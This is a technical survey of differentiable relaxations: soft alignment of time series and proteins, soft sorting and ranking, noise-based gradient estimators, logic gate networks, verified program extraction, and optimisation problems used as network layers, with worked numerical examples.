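This divergence is 0 for the series 0 and 1 compared with itself, and 0.07 for the flatter series. Blondel and colleagues prove that it is never negative, and zero only for identical series, when the cost is either the absolute difference between single numbers or a modified squared difference. For the plain squared difference, which they used in all their experiments, they prove only that the gradient is zero when the series are equal. Based on numerical tests, they conjecture that the divergence is also never negative, and zero only for identical series, with this cost.

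They tested the divergence on 84 classification datasets. With a classifier that assigns a series to the class with the nearest average, the divergence matched soft-DTW to within 1% or beat it on 82% of the datasets, while soft-DTW matched the divergence to within 1% or beat it on 56%. With a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example, the figures were 87% and 53%. The correction seems to help in practice, even where the proof is incomplete.

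Some alignment methods need more than a smooth minimum because their penalties also depend on a hard if-rule. Move-Split-Merge, an alternative to DTW, adds a penalty for stretching a series. The penalty is fixed if the extra point lies between its two neighbours and higher if it lies outside them. *Soft-MSM* (Holder and Bagnall, 2026) replaces this rule with a smooth gate, so gradients pass through the penalties as well as the search. On 112 datasets, it found better averages by the Move-Split-Merge measure than existing methods did, and it gave significantly better clustering and nearest-average classification than methods that use soft-DTW.

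### Learning to align proteins

Protein aligners use the same kind of grid. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and related proteins gain, lose and replace amino acids as they evolve. Biologists line up the proteins' sequences in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, in which each column should contain amino acids descended from the same position in a common ancestor. The Smith–Waterman algorithm aligns two sequences at a time by finding the path through the grid with the highest total match score minus gap penalties.

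The match scores usually come from a fixed table called BLOSUM, which depends only on the two amino acids. But how well one amino acid can replace another also depends on where it sits in the protein. Serine is small and attracts water, so on a protein's wet surface, evolution tends to replace it with other amino acids that attract water, while elsewhere only small ones may fit. In *End-to-end learning of multiple sequence alignments with differentiable Smith–Waterman*, Petti, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022) trained a network to produce scores that take this context into account. For each position, the network turns the amino acid and its neighbours into a list of 512 numbers, and the match score of two positions is the dot product of their lists. A smoothed Smith–Waterman algorithm then aligns each sequence with one chosen sequence, the query, and outputs the probability that each pair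 of positions matches.

In the first experiment, the aligner's output went to a statistical model that predicts contacts, the pairs of amino acids that touch when the protein folds. The model learns which columns of the alignment vary together, because positions in contact tend to change together. For each protein family, Petti and colleagues first trained the aligner to make columns that contained only one or a few kinds of amino acid, then trained the aligner and the contact model to guess hidden amino acids.

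They compared this with the same contact predictor trained on fixed alignments from the standard tool HHblits. Their accuracy measure is the share of correct contacts among the top predictions, averaged over numbers of predictions up to the length of the protein. The median gain was 0.007 over 193 protein families, 0.002 for families with at most 128 sequences, and 0.02 over 17 RNA families. These gains are small. The group had tuned the settings on proteins, so the RNA result might improve with tuning.

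Accuracy fell substantially when Petti and colleagues replaced the dynamic program with a looser matching procedure, and also when they skipped the first stage of training. The learned alignments were more consistent than those from HHblits, judging by BLOSUM scores between pairs of sequences, and tended to match more positions to the query. The group suspects that the aligner made the extra matches because the contact model can only make random predictions for amino acids that have no counterpart in the query. If so, the aligner was already adapting to a weakness in the contact model, though the alignments remained reasonable.

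### Aligning through AlphaFold 2

In the second experiment, Petti and colleagues connected the same aligner to AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence and an alignment of related sequences. AlphaFold also outputs a confidence estimate for each prediction. They kept AlphaFold's weights fixed and trained the aligner to raise this confidence, without using the true structures.

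They chose four protein domains from CASP14, a structure prediction contest, because AlphaFold's accuracy on them depended heavily on the alignment. For each domain they ran the training 180 times, with different learning rates, random starts and amounts of smoothing, and kept the alignment that gave the highest confidence. Compared with a standard alignment of the same sequences by the tool MMseqs2, confidence rose for all four domains and the predicted structure improved for three. The table gives the error for these three, measured as the typical distance in ångströms between predicted and true atom positions. The last column gives the error when the group kept the standard alignment but removed the most distantly related sequences.

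| Domain | Standard alignment | Learned alignment | Standard alignment without distant sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1039-D1 | 7.62 | 2.66 | 2.79 |
| T1064-D1 | 3.46 | 1.47 | 12.11 |
| T1070-D1 | 9.91 | 2.75 | 4.51 |

The learned alignments, however, were nonsensical. In one, a short pattern shared by the related proteins was scattered across different columns, although MMseqs2 had lined it up neatly. Some almost identical sequences were aligned with the query in completely different ways. BLOSUM scores between pairs of sequences were much lower than in the standard alignments, the opposite of the result with the contact predictor.

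One possible explanation is that AlphaFold uses only some of the sequences, so bad alignments of the others do no harm or even help to exclude them. The last column of the table partly supports this. For T1039-D1, the query and a single close relative did about as well as the learned alignment of all the sequences. But for T1064-D1, removing two sequences that were almost certainly unrelated to the query made the prediction far worse. Petti and colleagues did not settle how AlphaFold uses the alignment. They compare their result to images that people adjust until a classifier is confident about them, which are often unrecognisable.

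For each sequence, the aligner still produced a mixture of valid alignments that kept the amino acids in order, as it would with any parameters. But this guarantee applies only to each sequence's alignment with the query. The algorithm doesn't make the alignments of different sequences consistent with each other, or ensure that matched positions share an ancestor. Whether they do depends on the match scores, which training could set to anything that raised AlphaFold's confidence. A sensible alignment wasn't necessary for that, whereas in the contact predictor it was a good way to lower the loss, because hidden amino acids are easier to guess when each column contains similar ones.

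The group picked the four domains for their sensitivity, so the result shows that such alignments exist but not how often training would find them. The confidence score would not have revealed the problem, since it rose even for the fourth domain, whose structure did not improve. People found it because the aligner's output was still a table they could read and check against BLOSUM. Petti and colleagues suggest penalizing inconsistent alignments in the loss but did not test this.

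Another option is to train the aligner on a measure of the alignment itself. Becker and Stanke (2024), in *learnMSA2*, align all the sequences to a hidden Markov model of the protein family, which has a separate distribution of amino acids for each conserved position. The forward algorithm sums over every alignment, and gradient descent raises the probability the model gives the unaligned sequences. After training, the program takes the most probable path through the model for each sequence. In Petti's method, by contrast, amino acids with no counterpart in the query stay unaligned.

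The new version also uses numerical descriptions of each amino acid in its context, produced by a large network trained on protein sequences. A small network compresses these to 16 numbers per amino acid. Becker and Stanke train this small network on known alignments and then freeze it, so fitting a particular family cannot change what the numbers represent. Training also involves no structure predictor whose quirks could distort the alignment. Measured against reference alignments, learnMSA2 got on average almost 6 percentage points more columns right than the best competing program that used amino acids alone.

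## Smooth versions of sorting, ranking and discrete choice

An alignment algorithm chooses one path out of many. Other programs make simpler choices, such as sorting a list, ranking search results, keeping the k highest scores or picking one option. These steps block training for the same reason the hard path did, and researchers have found several ways around them.

### Why the gradients are useless

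Suppose a search engine gives three pages the scores 2.0, 1.5 and 0.3, but the reader wanted the second page. Raising that page's score to 1.6 doesn't change the ranking, so the derivative of a loss computed from the ranks is zero, as it was when the system rounded the ball's range.

Sorted values behave a little better, because each is a copy of one input and passes its gradient back to that input. But if the program keeps only the highest score, only that score gets a gradient, as in the Viterbi search. Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *SoftJAX & SoftTorch*, give an example from a robot simulator, whose collision routine picks four corners of the polygon where two bodies touch. If the polygon has five corners, the one left out gets no gradient.

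Their two libraries collect smooth replacements for such operations. Blondel and Roulet divide smoothing methods into those that add a penalty to an optimisation problem, as the smoothed maximum does, and those that average over random noise. A program can also run the hard operation unchanged and replace only its derivative.

### Soft swaps

A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons. Each one looks at two positions and puts the smaller number first. The data never affect which positions the network compares, so the only discrete step is the swap. Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues (2021) replaced it with a blend. For inputs a and b, the weight is

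w = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)/τ)),

where τ is the temperature, and the outputs are

lower = w·b + (1 − w)·a, higher = w·a + (1 − w)·b.

The steepness of the weight is one divided by the temperature. For a = 4 and b = 1:

| Steepness | Weight | Lower output | Higher output | Derivative of the lower output with respect to the 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.574 | 2.28 | 2.72 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.953 | 1.14 | 3.86 | −0.09 |
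| 10 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 4.00 | nearly 0 |

The outputs always add up to 5, because whatever one loses, the other gains. The sorted values are exact only in the limit of infinite steepness, but at steepness 10 the error is negligible.

The last column shows that the soft minimum of 4 and 1 at steepness 1 falls as the 4 grows, while the true minimum stays at 1. This happens because a bigger difference brings the swap closer to complete. A loss that penalizes a larger minimum would therefore push the 4 up.

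### Soft permutation matrices

Sorting n numbers amounts to multiplying the list by a permutation matrix, an n by n grid with a single 1 in every row and column and zeros elsewhere. A soft version replaces the ones and zeros with weights, and row i contains the weight of each input in the i-th smallest output.

Cuturi, Teboul and Vert (2019) obtained the weights from optimal transport, the problem of moving a quantity from one set of places to another as cheaply as possible. The inputs x (rescaled to lie between 0 and 1) are the starting points, and evenly spaced anchors y, in increasing order, are the destinations. The matrix P minimises

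sum of P(i, j)·(x(j) − y(i))² + τ·(sum of P(i, j)·(log P(i, j) − 1)),

subject to every row and column adding up to one. Large inputs go to large anchors because those trips are cheap. The usual solver, the Sinkhorn algorithm, rescales rows and columns in turn until both add up. For a top-k choice, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2020) used k ordinary anchors and sent all the other inputs to one shared anchor, which shrinks the matrix from n rows to k + 1.

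SoftSort (Prillo and Eisenschlos, 2020) avoids the repeated rescaling. It sorts the list the ordinary way to get s(1), …, s(n), and then uses those values as the anchors:

P(i, j) is proportional to e^(−|s(i) − x(j)|/τ) within each row.

NeuralSort (Grover, Wang and colleagues, 2019) starts from the median, the value whose total distance to all the others is smallest. If d(j) is the total distance from x(j) to the rest of the list,

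P(i, j) is proportional to e^(((2i − n − 1)·x(j) − d(j))/τ) within each row.

The first term favours small numbers in the earlier rows and large ones in the later rows. It vanishes in the middle row, where the weights favour the median.

For the list 4, 1 both formulas reproduce the soft swap exactly. With three numbers they part ways. These are the results for 4, 1, 2 at temperature 1, together with a fourth method, described below:

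| Method | Smallest | Middle | Largest | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard sort | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| SoftSort | 1.36 | 1.94 | 3.65 | 6.95 |
| NeuralSort | 1.27 | 1.94 | 3.75 | 6.95 |
| Projection onto the permutahedron | 1.33 | 2.33 | 3.33 | 7 |

SoftSort and NeuralSort make each row of the matrix add up to one but not each column, so the input 4 gets a total weight slightly below one and the outputs add up to slightly less than the inputs. Optimal transport preserves the total once its solver has converged.

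### Projection onto the permutahedron

All the matrix methods need at least on the order of n² operations to sort n numbers. *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking* (Blondel, Teboul and colleagues, 2020) avoids the matrix by using the permutahedron of the list, the shape whose corners are all the list's orderings. For three different numbers, this is a flat hexagon, possibly an irregular one. The hard sort picks the corner where the numbers increase. The soft version divides the vector 1, 2, …, n by τ and takes the point of the shape nearest to the result. If that point is a corner, the output is the exact sort. Otherwise, it is a blend of orderings.

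In the example, the entries of the vector 1, 2, 3 add up to 6 instead of 7, so adding a third to each gives the nearest point, 1.33, 2.33, 3.33. At temperature 0.5 or below, the nearest point is the corner 1, 2, 4. This method therefore gives the exact result at a nonzero temperature, which the logistic swap does not.

Soft ranks come from the same method with the roles reversed, by projecting the negated scores onto the permutahedron of 1, 2, …, n. At temperature 10, the soft ranks of 4, 1 and 2 are 1.83, 2.13 and 2.03, and raising the top score by 1 lowers its rank by 0.07. At temperature 1, the ranks are exactly 1, 3 and 2, and the derivative is zero again, which is the problem the method was meant to solve.

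The projection can be computed without a search. An earlier paper, *Structured Prediction with Projection Oracles* (2019), describes how it reduces to an ordinary sort followed by isotonic regression, which averages out-of-order neighbours to find the closest sequence that never changes direction. Blondel and Teboul's group computed the result exactly in time proportional to n log n and its derivative in time proportional to n, and they report a speed-up of about ten times over the n² methods. They used it, among other things, to train on Spearman's rank correlation, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings. The method returns sorted values or ranks but no matrix, so a program that needs to know which input ended up where has to use another method.

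### Noise, and derivatives for hard operations

Adding noise to a discrete choice makes its average smooth, while each choice stays discrete. To pick each option with exactly its probability π, one draws a random number u between 0 and 1 for each option, computes the Gumbel noise g = −log(−log u), and picks the option with the highest log π + g. Gumbel-softmax, which two groups published in 2017, replaces this hard pick with weights proportional to e^((log π + g)/τ), where τ is a temperature.

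The scores 3 and 2 from the last section give probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. If the uniform draws used to generate the Gumbel noise are 0.3 and 0.8, the second option wins this time. Its weight is 0.665 at temperature 1 and 0.999 at temperature 0.1. Over many draws, the first option still wins about 73.1% of the time.

Berthet, Blondel and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to any solver that maximises a score. They add noise εZ to the solver's inputs θ, run it many times and average the answers. If Z follows the normal distribution, the derivative of that average with respect to input j is the mean of (answer × Z(j))/ε. Computing it requires only the solver's answers, not its code. With scores 3 and 2 and ε = 1, the first option wins 76% of runs, and the derivative of that share with respect to the first score is 0.22. With ε = 0.1, the first option wins practically every run and the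 true derivative is almost zero, but the estimate averages random numbers multiplied by ten, so even a hundred runs leave an error of about 1.

The straight-through estimator does no smoothing in the forward run. With f the hard function and f_τ its soft version, the program computes

stop(f) + f_τ − stop(f_τ),

where "stop" tells the software to treat a value as a constant. The soft terms cancel, so the value is exactly f, but the derivative is that of f_τ. Combined with Gumbel noise, it runs a single sampled option forward and differentiates the soft weights backward.

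Paulus and colleagues point out that applying the estimator to each function separately can block the gradient. Suppose a program multiplies two functions that output zero for negative inputs, and both inputs are −1. The product rule multiplies each function's soft derivative by the other's hard value, which is zero, so both inputs get a gradient of zero. Applying the estimator once to the whole product, with a common smooth version of the function at temperature 1, gives each input a derivative of 0.08, but it requires running the whole calculation twice, once hard and once soft.

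For solvers that minimise a cost, Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues (2020) found a gradient that needs only one extra solver call. Let y be the solver's answer for costs c, and G the derivative of the loss with respect to y. The method runs the solver again with costs c + λG, for a chosen λ > 0, to get y′. It then uses (y′ − y)/λ as the derivative of the loss with respect to the costs. For example, if options A and B cost 2 and 3, the solver picks A. Suppose B was right and G is (1, −1). With λ = 1 the new costs are 3 and 2, so the solver switches to B and the gradient is (−1, 1). Gradient descent then raises A's cost and lowers B's. With λ = 0.4 the new costs are 2.4 and 2.6, so the solver picks A again and the gradient is zero.

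### Choosing a method and a temperature

As with the smoothed maximum, a high temperature distorts the output and a low one degrades the gradient. In Paulus and colleagues' collision routine, the four contact points gradually merge into one as the temperature rises, which makes the result useless for simulation. At a temperature of 0.01 the routine picks nearly the right corners, but the gradients become so large that they recommend capping them. The soft swap has a similar problem, because its weight barely responds when the inputs are far apart, while at a tie its slope is 1/(4τ), or 25 at a temperature of 0.01. Lowering the temperature of a relaxation therefore makes some gradients vanish and others explode, whereas with noise-based estimators it makes the gradient estimates noisier.

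The table compares the methods. Paulus and colleagues measured the times by sorting 4,096 numbers and computing the gradient on a consumer graphics card.

| Method | Cost | Forward output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting network with soft swaps | 1.0 ms, about 3.8 times the hard sort | Blend; exact only in the limit | Smooth, sometimes with the wrong sign |
| SoftSort | 16 ms | Blend; total not kept | Kinks at ties |
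| NeuralSort | 37 ms | Blend; total not kept | Smooth in the library's version |
| Optimal transport | Among the slowest | Blend; total kept | Smooth with the entropy penalty |
| Permutahedron projection | Least memory, about 420 kB | Exact below some temperature | Kinks; ranks go flat when exact |
| Gumbel noise, straight-through | One draw per step | One hard choice | Biased and noisy |
| Perturbed solver | Many solver runs | Average of hard answers | Noisy when ε is small |
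| Black-box gradient | Two solver runs | Exact | Zero if λ is too small |

The permutahedron projection needs fewer operations than the matrix methods as lists grow, but the sorting network was the fastest soft method on this hardware because it does many simple swaps in parallel.

### Trained soft, run hard

Engineers often train with a relaxation and then switch back to the hard operation, as Mensch and Blondel did with their music aligner. Gradient descent improves the relaxed program, so the hard one may perform worse.

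Logic gate networks make this gap easy to measure. Each neuron applies one of the 16 two-input logic gates, such as AND or OR, so the finished network runs on very simple hardware. During training, a neuron computes a weighted average of all 16 gates' outputs. After training, the engineer keeps only the highest-weighted gate in each neuron.

Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) found in *Mind the Gap* that this last step can lower accuracy by about 3% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. This drop in accuracy, or gap, was larger and closed more slowly in deeper networks, but was small on simpler images such as handwritten digits. They then trained with Gumbel noise and the straight-through estimator, so that each neuron also used one gate at a time during training. This shrank the gap by 98% and reached the same accuracy up to 4.5 times faster. With the noise alone, accuracy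 rose slightly faster but the gap was larger.

The temperature τ affected training speed more than final accuracy. Training was much slower at temperatures above 1 or below 0.1, but final accuracy clearly differed only at the extremes of 0.01 and 2. Yousefi and colleagues explain the benefit of noise with an expansion in which noise penalises sharp curvature of the loss in proportion to 1/τ². The terms they drop grow like 1/τ³, so the expansion is weak evidence at low temperatures, although they did measure flatter losses there.

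The gap can also close without such measures. In *LILogic Net* (2025), a logic gate network that also learns which neurons to connect, rounding changed the accuracy a lot early in training but by less than 0.1 percentage points at the end, when the network's choices of gates had become nearly discrete.

However, Gerlach (2026) proves in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* that a soft network can be optimal, with every gate arbitrarily close to certain, and still round to a network that is worse than the best hard one by a fixed amount. For example, each neuron in a chain of 1,000 might put 99.5% of its weight on the gate that copies its input and 0.5% on the gate that always outputs 1. If a 0 goes in, the soft chain outputs 0.993, because the small contributions add up. After rounding, every neuron copies its input, so the chain outputs 0, whereas a hard chain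 with one "always 1" gate would output 1.

Gerlach also tested whether a neuron's certainty about its gate predicts the damage from rounding. He took networks trained on CIFAR-10, fixed one neuron at a time to its most probable gate and measured the change in the loss. The neuron's certainty was a poor predictor of that change. A better one was the derivative of the loss with respect to the neuron's output, multiplied by the change in output that rounding would cause. The ordinary backward pass supplies this derivative with almost no extra computation. However, the prediction worked only for the gate that the neuron already preferred. When Gerlach used it to search for the best gate, it often selected changes too large for the derivative to be a good guide, and the loss rose. His training procedure therefore fixes a neuron to its preferred gate only after the predicted effect has stayed favourable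 for several checks in a row.

### Extracting a program and proving it correct

Rounding can introduce errors, but the rounded program can be checked, as Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) do for small algorithms in *Differentiable Exact Learning*. Their learner is a controller on an unlimited grid of symbols. At each step it reads one cell, writes a symbol and moves. It trains on recordings of what an expert program read, wrote and did, which leave out the expert's internal state. The controller's own state is a list of numbers, which it multiplies by a trained matrix chosen by the symbol it reads. In a second version, a softmax turns each column of the matrices into probabilities, much like the weights over logic gates.

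The tasks were schoolbook addition and multiplication, in binary and decimal, and a universal interpreter, which reads the description of a Turing machine (a simple computer) from the grid and simulates it. The group varied the training settings and counted the runs that made no mistakes at the longest test length.

| Task | Longest training input | Longest test | Plain controller | Softmax controller |
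|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Decimal addition | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 | Could not fit training data |
| Binary multiplication | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Decimal multiplication | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 2 of 9 | Could not fit training data |
| Universal interpreter | 5 symbols | 500 symbols | 3 of 6 | 2 of 9 |

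The plain controllers for binary addition learned from 25 recordings. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers can take 50 million steps, all of which have to be right. All nine binary-addition runs passed on random numbers at full length, but harder tests, such as numbers made of one repeated digit, which force long carries, exposed faults in four of the controllers. The softmax controllers failed on decimal tasks because their probabilities quickly went to nearly 0 or 1, so the gradients vanished and learning stalled.

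A controller can pass every test and still fail on longer inputs. The group built a 14-state controller for binary addition that matches the expert on every input of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. They also proved that no general method can calculate a sufficient test length for every pair of such controllers.

They therefore extract a discrete program by a fixed rule. For the softmax controllers, they continue training with a growing penalty on probabilities that are not close to 0 or 1, then take the largest entry of each column. For the plain controllers, they run the controller, group internal states that lie close together, and merge groups until each combination of state and symbol leads to a single next state. If two merged states require different actions, the procedure halves the distance used for grouping and starts again.

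The check compares the extracted program with the expert's algorithm. Each state of the program corresponds to one or more phases of the algorithm, such as "carry the one". For every phase and every symbol that can occur there, a computer program checks that both write the same symbol, make the same move and reach matching phases. Annealed binary addition needs 52 of these checks and decimal multiplication 1,509. An induction argument then extends the match to inputs of any length. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, and Papazov and colleagues verified them. The eight proofs cover all five tasks for the plain controllers and the three non-decimal tasks for the softmax controllers.

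The proofs apply to the extracted programs. Extending them to the softmax controllers requires assuming that stray probability in the internal state stays below a limit on every input and at every step and, for the plain controllers, that further runs would never change the extracted state graph. Finite tests support these assumptions but can't prove them. The proofs also need the expert program for comparison, so they show that training rediscovered a known algorithm. A newly invented algorithm would need a separate specification of correctness.

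## Optimisation problems as network layers

The permutahedron projection in the last section solves a small optimisation problem when it finds the point of the permutahedron nearest to a given vector. A network layer can also solve far more general problems. It uses the previous layer's output to set up a problem with constraints, then outputs the solution. The constraints might be the limits of a motor or the rules of a puzzle.

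Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, built such a layer for quadratic programs. The layer chooses a list of numbers z to minimise

½ zᵀQz + qᵀz, subject to Az = b and Gz ≤ h.

Q and q define the objective, A and b the equality constraints, and G and h the inequality constraints. Each can be fixed, trained or output by the previous layer. The solution usually has no formula, so the chain rule can't be applied to it directly. Implicit differentiation instead finds the derivative by differentiating known equations that the solution satisfies.

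### The gradient of a small projection

Suppose a network outputs x = (3, 1), and the first coordinate must not exceed a limit h = 2. The layer returns the nearest allowed point, (2, 1), which minimises ½(z₁ − 3)² + ½(z₂ − 1)² subject to z₁ ≤ 2.

The equations that the answer satisfies contain one extra number, the multiplier λ. It is never negative, and it measures how hard the limit pushes the solution back:

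z₁ − x₁ + λ = 0

z₂ − x₂ = 0

λ(z₁ − h) = 0

The third equation holds if the solution lies on the limit or if the limit exerts no push. Here the solution is on the limit and λ = 1. If x and h now change by small amounts dx₁, dx₂ and dh, the equations must still hold, so the changes satisfy

dz₁ − dx₁ + dλ = 0

dz₂ − dx₂ = 0

(z₁ − h)dλ + λ(dz₁ − dh) = 0

Since z₁ − h is 0 and λ is 1, the last line becomes dz₁ = dh. The first output therefore has a derivative of 1 with respect to the limit and 0 with respect to the first input. The second output has a derivative of 1 with respect to the second input.

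The zero derivative can stall training. If the correct value of z₁ is 1.5, the loss (z₁ − 1.5)² has a derivative of 1 at z₁ = 2, but none of it reaches x₁. The network keeps producing 3, although an output of 1.5 would pass through the layer unchanged. If the limit is trainable, all of the gradient goes to it. If a correct value in the training data is 2.5, above the limit, the derivative of the loss is −1, and a step of a tenth of the gradient moves the limit from 2 to 2.1. A limit that serves as a safety rule therefore has to stay fixed during training, like the drone's five degrees in the first section.

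The projection removes only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the boundary. For example, the limit z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2 sends the point (3, 1) to (2, 0). If the loss has the same gradient for both outputs, the inputs receive no gradient. If the loss depends only on z₁, x₁ receives half of its gradient and x₂ receives the negative of that half, so a gradient step moves the output along the boundary.

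When the limit is slack, for example at x₁ = 1.5, λ is zero and z₁ − h is −0.5. The third equation then gives dλ = 0, so dz₁ = dx₁ and the limit gets no gradient. At x₁ = 2, both λ and z₁ − h are zero, so the equation doesn't determine dz₁, and the slope dz₁/dx₁ jumps from 1 to 0. Amos and Kolter prove that such points have measure zero if the cost is strictly convex and no equality constraint repeats another.

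For larger problems, the same steps lead to one system of linear equations, which the backward pass solves once for the gradient it receives, without computing every derivative separately. Amos and Kolter's solver already factorises almost the same matrix to find the answer, so the backward pass adds very little time. Their solver took 0.18 seconds on a graphics card to solve 128 problems, each with 100 variables and 100 inequalities, while the commercial solver Gurobi took 4.7 seconds on an ordinary processor. Their solver's running time still grows with the cube of the problem's size, and in 2017 they put the practical limit below 1,000 variables.

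Programmers also had to convert their problems into the layer's standard form by hand. *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (Agrawal, Amos and colleagues, 2019) automated this for convex problems, a broad class in which any local minimum is also a global one. The programmer writes the problem in something close to mathematical notation. The software turns the problem's parameters into a standard-form problem, calls a solver and converts the solution back. Both conversions multiply by a fixed matrix and add a constant, so their derivatives are simple, and implicit differentiation handles the solver. This requires some restrictions on the notation. For example, a programmer can't multiply two parameters p₁ and p₂ directly, but can introduce a variable s, require s = p₂ and write p₁s.

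### Learning the constraints

So far the engineer has written the problem and the network has supplied its inputs. Amos and Kolter also trained the problem itself. In one experiment, the layer had to recover signals made of flat stretches from noisy copies. The classical method, total variation denoising, looks for a signal close to the noisy one and adds a penalty for each difference between neighbouring points. A matrix D computes these differences. The table gives the mean squared error on new signals:

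| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 29.8 |
| Optimisation layer, D trained from random numbers | 53.3 |
| Total variation, D fixed | 16.5 |
| Optimisation layer, D trained from the classical values | 14.4 |

Training improved on the classical method by about 12% when it started from the classical matrix. Starting from random numbers gave the worst result of all, but a person could still recognise the right idea in the learned matrix, which looked much like the classical one, with mostly zeros and a few neighbouring entries of opposite sign. Amos and Kolter attribute the error to too much smoothing.

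The second experiment used 4 by 4 Sudoku. The layer had a trainable equality constraint Az = b and was trained on 9,000 puzzles and their solutions, without being given the rules. It learned most of the constraints within three passes through the data and did much better on 1,000 new puzzles than a ten-layer convolutional network, which overfitted its training set. On every puzzle, the solver satisfies the learned equations to numerical precision. Whether the filled grid obeys the rules of Sudoku depends on whether training found the right equations.

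The learned equations are also not unique. Multiplying a row of A and the matching entry of b by five doesn't change the solution, just as 5z₁ ≤ 10 is the same limit as z₁ ≤ 2. So the data can't identify the individual entries, and Amos and Kolter list this non-uniqueness among the reasons such layers need more tuning than ordinary ones.

### Differentiating the answer or the steps

Unrolling is an alternative to implicit differentiation. Most solvers repeat an update until the answer stops changing, and unrolling applies ordinary automatic differentiation to each update. The next section uses it for solvers whose steps have trained parameters. Unrolling requires no equations that the answer must satisfy, but in reverse mode the program has to store every intermediate result, and the differentiation has to fit the particular algorithm. Implicit differentiation needs only the final answer,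 so Agrawal and colleagues can pair their layer with any solver for their standard form.

The two methods also make different errors when the solver stops early. One example is gradient descent on ½ux², starting from x = 10 with a step size of 0.1. The minimum is at zero for every positive u, so the correct derivative of the answer with respect to u is also zero. At u = 1, each update multiplies x by 0.9, so the answer after k updates is 10 × 0.9ᵏ, and differentiating through the updates gives −k × 0.9ᵏ⁻¹. The implicit method differentiates the equation x = x − 0.1ux, which holds at convergence, and gives −x/u, evaluated at the x where the solver stopped.

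| Updates | Answer | Derivative through the updates | Implicit derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| 1 | 9 | −1 | −9 |
| 10 | 3.49 | −3.87 | −3.49 |
| 20 | 1.22 | −2.70 | −1.22 |
| 50 | 0.052 | −0.286 | −0.052 |
| 100 | 0.0003 | −0.0030 | −0.0003 |

The answer improves at every update, but the derivative obtained by differentiating through the updates gets worse for the first nine and then recovers slowly. After 100 updates, its error is still about 11 times that of the implicit derivative. In the first few updates, however, the implicit derivative is less accurate, because it relies on an equation that the current x is far from satisfying.

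Researchers call this early growth the curse of unrolling. Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, credit Scieur and colleagues with the first study of it, which covered only quadratic problems like this one. They extend the analysis to any smooth update that brings all starting points closer together by at least a factor ρ. After k updates, the error of the derivative is at most

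ρᵏ × (initial error of the derivative) + kρᵏ⁻¹ × Γ × (initial error of the answer),

where Γ depends on how fast the update's own derivatives change. The factor k makes the second term grow before it shrinks. It is there because the program evaluates the derivative of each early update at a point far from the solution, and these errors add up. The formula is only an upper limit, so it shows when the curse can happen and doesn't prove that it will.

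The remedy is to leave the early updates out of the differentiation. If the program in the example runs 20 updates before it starts recording derivatives, the derivative's error never exceeds 0.47, compared with 3.87 before. This also saves computation. Mehmood and colleagues calculate that if a derivative step takes three times as long as an update, a program that runs 500 of each could instead run 800 updates and 400 derivative steps in the same time. The best cut-off depends on quantities such as ρ that people rarely know. Starting the solver from its answer in the previous training step has a similar effect, because it then begins close to the solution. Many programs already do this for speed.

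The weak point of implicit differentiation is its linear system, which may have no unique solution at a kink such as x₁ = 2 in the projection. Agrawal and colleagues' software then returns a least-squares solution, a heuristic that may not be the derivative of any function.

### Constraints that hold for any weights

The usual way to make a network respect a constraint is to add a penalty to its loss for breaking it. This does not guarantee that the network will satisfy the constraint on new inputs, and it sometimes leaves the problem with no solution. For example, minimising −z subject to z ≤ 2 gives z = 2. If we replace the constraint with a penalty of 0.5 for each unit above 2, the total keeps falling as z grows.

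A projection as the network's last layer gives a guarantee by construction instead. For a single linear limit a·z ≤ b, the projection has a formula:

z = y − (a/|a|²) × max(a·y − b, 0),

where y is the network's raw output. If y satisfies the limit, it passes through unchanged. Otherwise the layer moves it straight to the boundary. *Stable and Interpretable Multi-Mode Rheological Universal Differential Equations* (2026), a work on modelling how materials flow, uses this formula to stop a network's correction from breaking a thermodynamic inequality.

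With several limits, there is no such formula for the nearest point. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) therefore uses a formula that moves each violated quantity to its limit and leaves the satisfied ones unchanged, instead of finding the nearest point. Suppose the limits are z₁ ≤ 2 and z₁ + z₂ ≤ 5, and the network again outputs (3, 1). The layer lowers z₁ to 2 and keeps the sum at 4, which is allowed, so it returns (2, 2). The nearest allowed point is (2, 1), because lowering z₁ alone satisfies both limits, but the layer also raises z₂ to keep the sum unchanged.

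The formula requires that some allowed output exist for every input and that the rows of the constraint matrix be linearly independent, so there can't be more rows than outputs. Min and Azizan prove that if the plain network can approximate every function in some class, the network with the layer can approximate every function in that class that obeys the constraints.

In the first experiment, a network learned a curve that had to avoid certain regions. It trained on 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2 and was tested from −2 to 2. The mean squared error was 0.16 with the layer, 1.85 for a plain network and 2.36 for one trained with penalties. The worst violation was larger with penalties (3.70) than for the plain network (3.16), because the penalties acted only where there were training points. The network with the layer had no violations anywhere.

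*Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) computes the true nearest point to the network's raw output in any convex set of allowed outputs. It splits the constraints into two sets that are each easy to project onto, and alternates between them. For example, it turns the limit z₁ + z₂ ≤ 5 into an equation, w = z₁ + z₂, and a simple limit, w ≤ 5. The backward pass uses implicit differentiation. After any finite number of rounds, the output satisfies the equations exactly but the inequalities only approximately. More rounds bring the output as close as one likes, so engineers can choose how large a violation to accept and check that the output stays within it.

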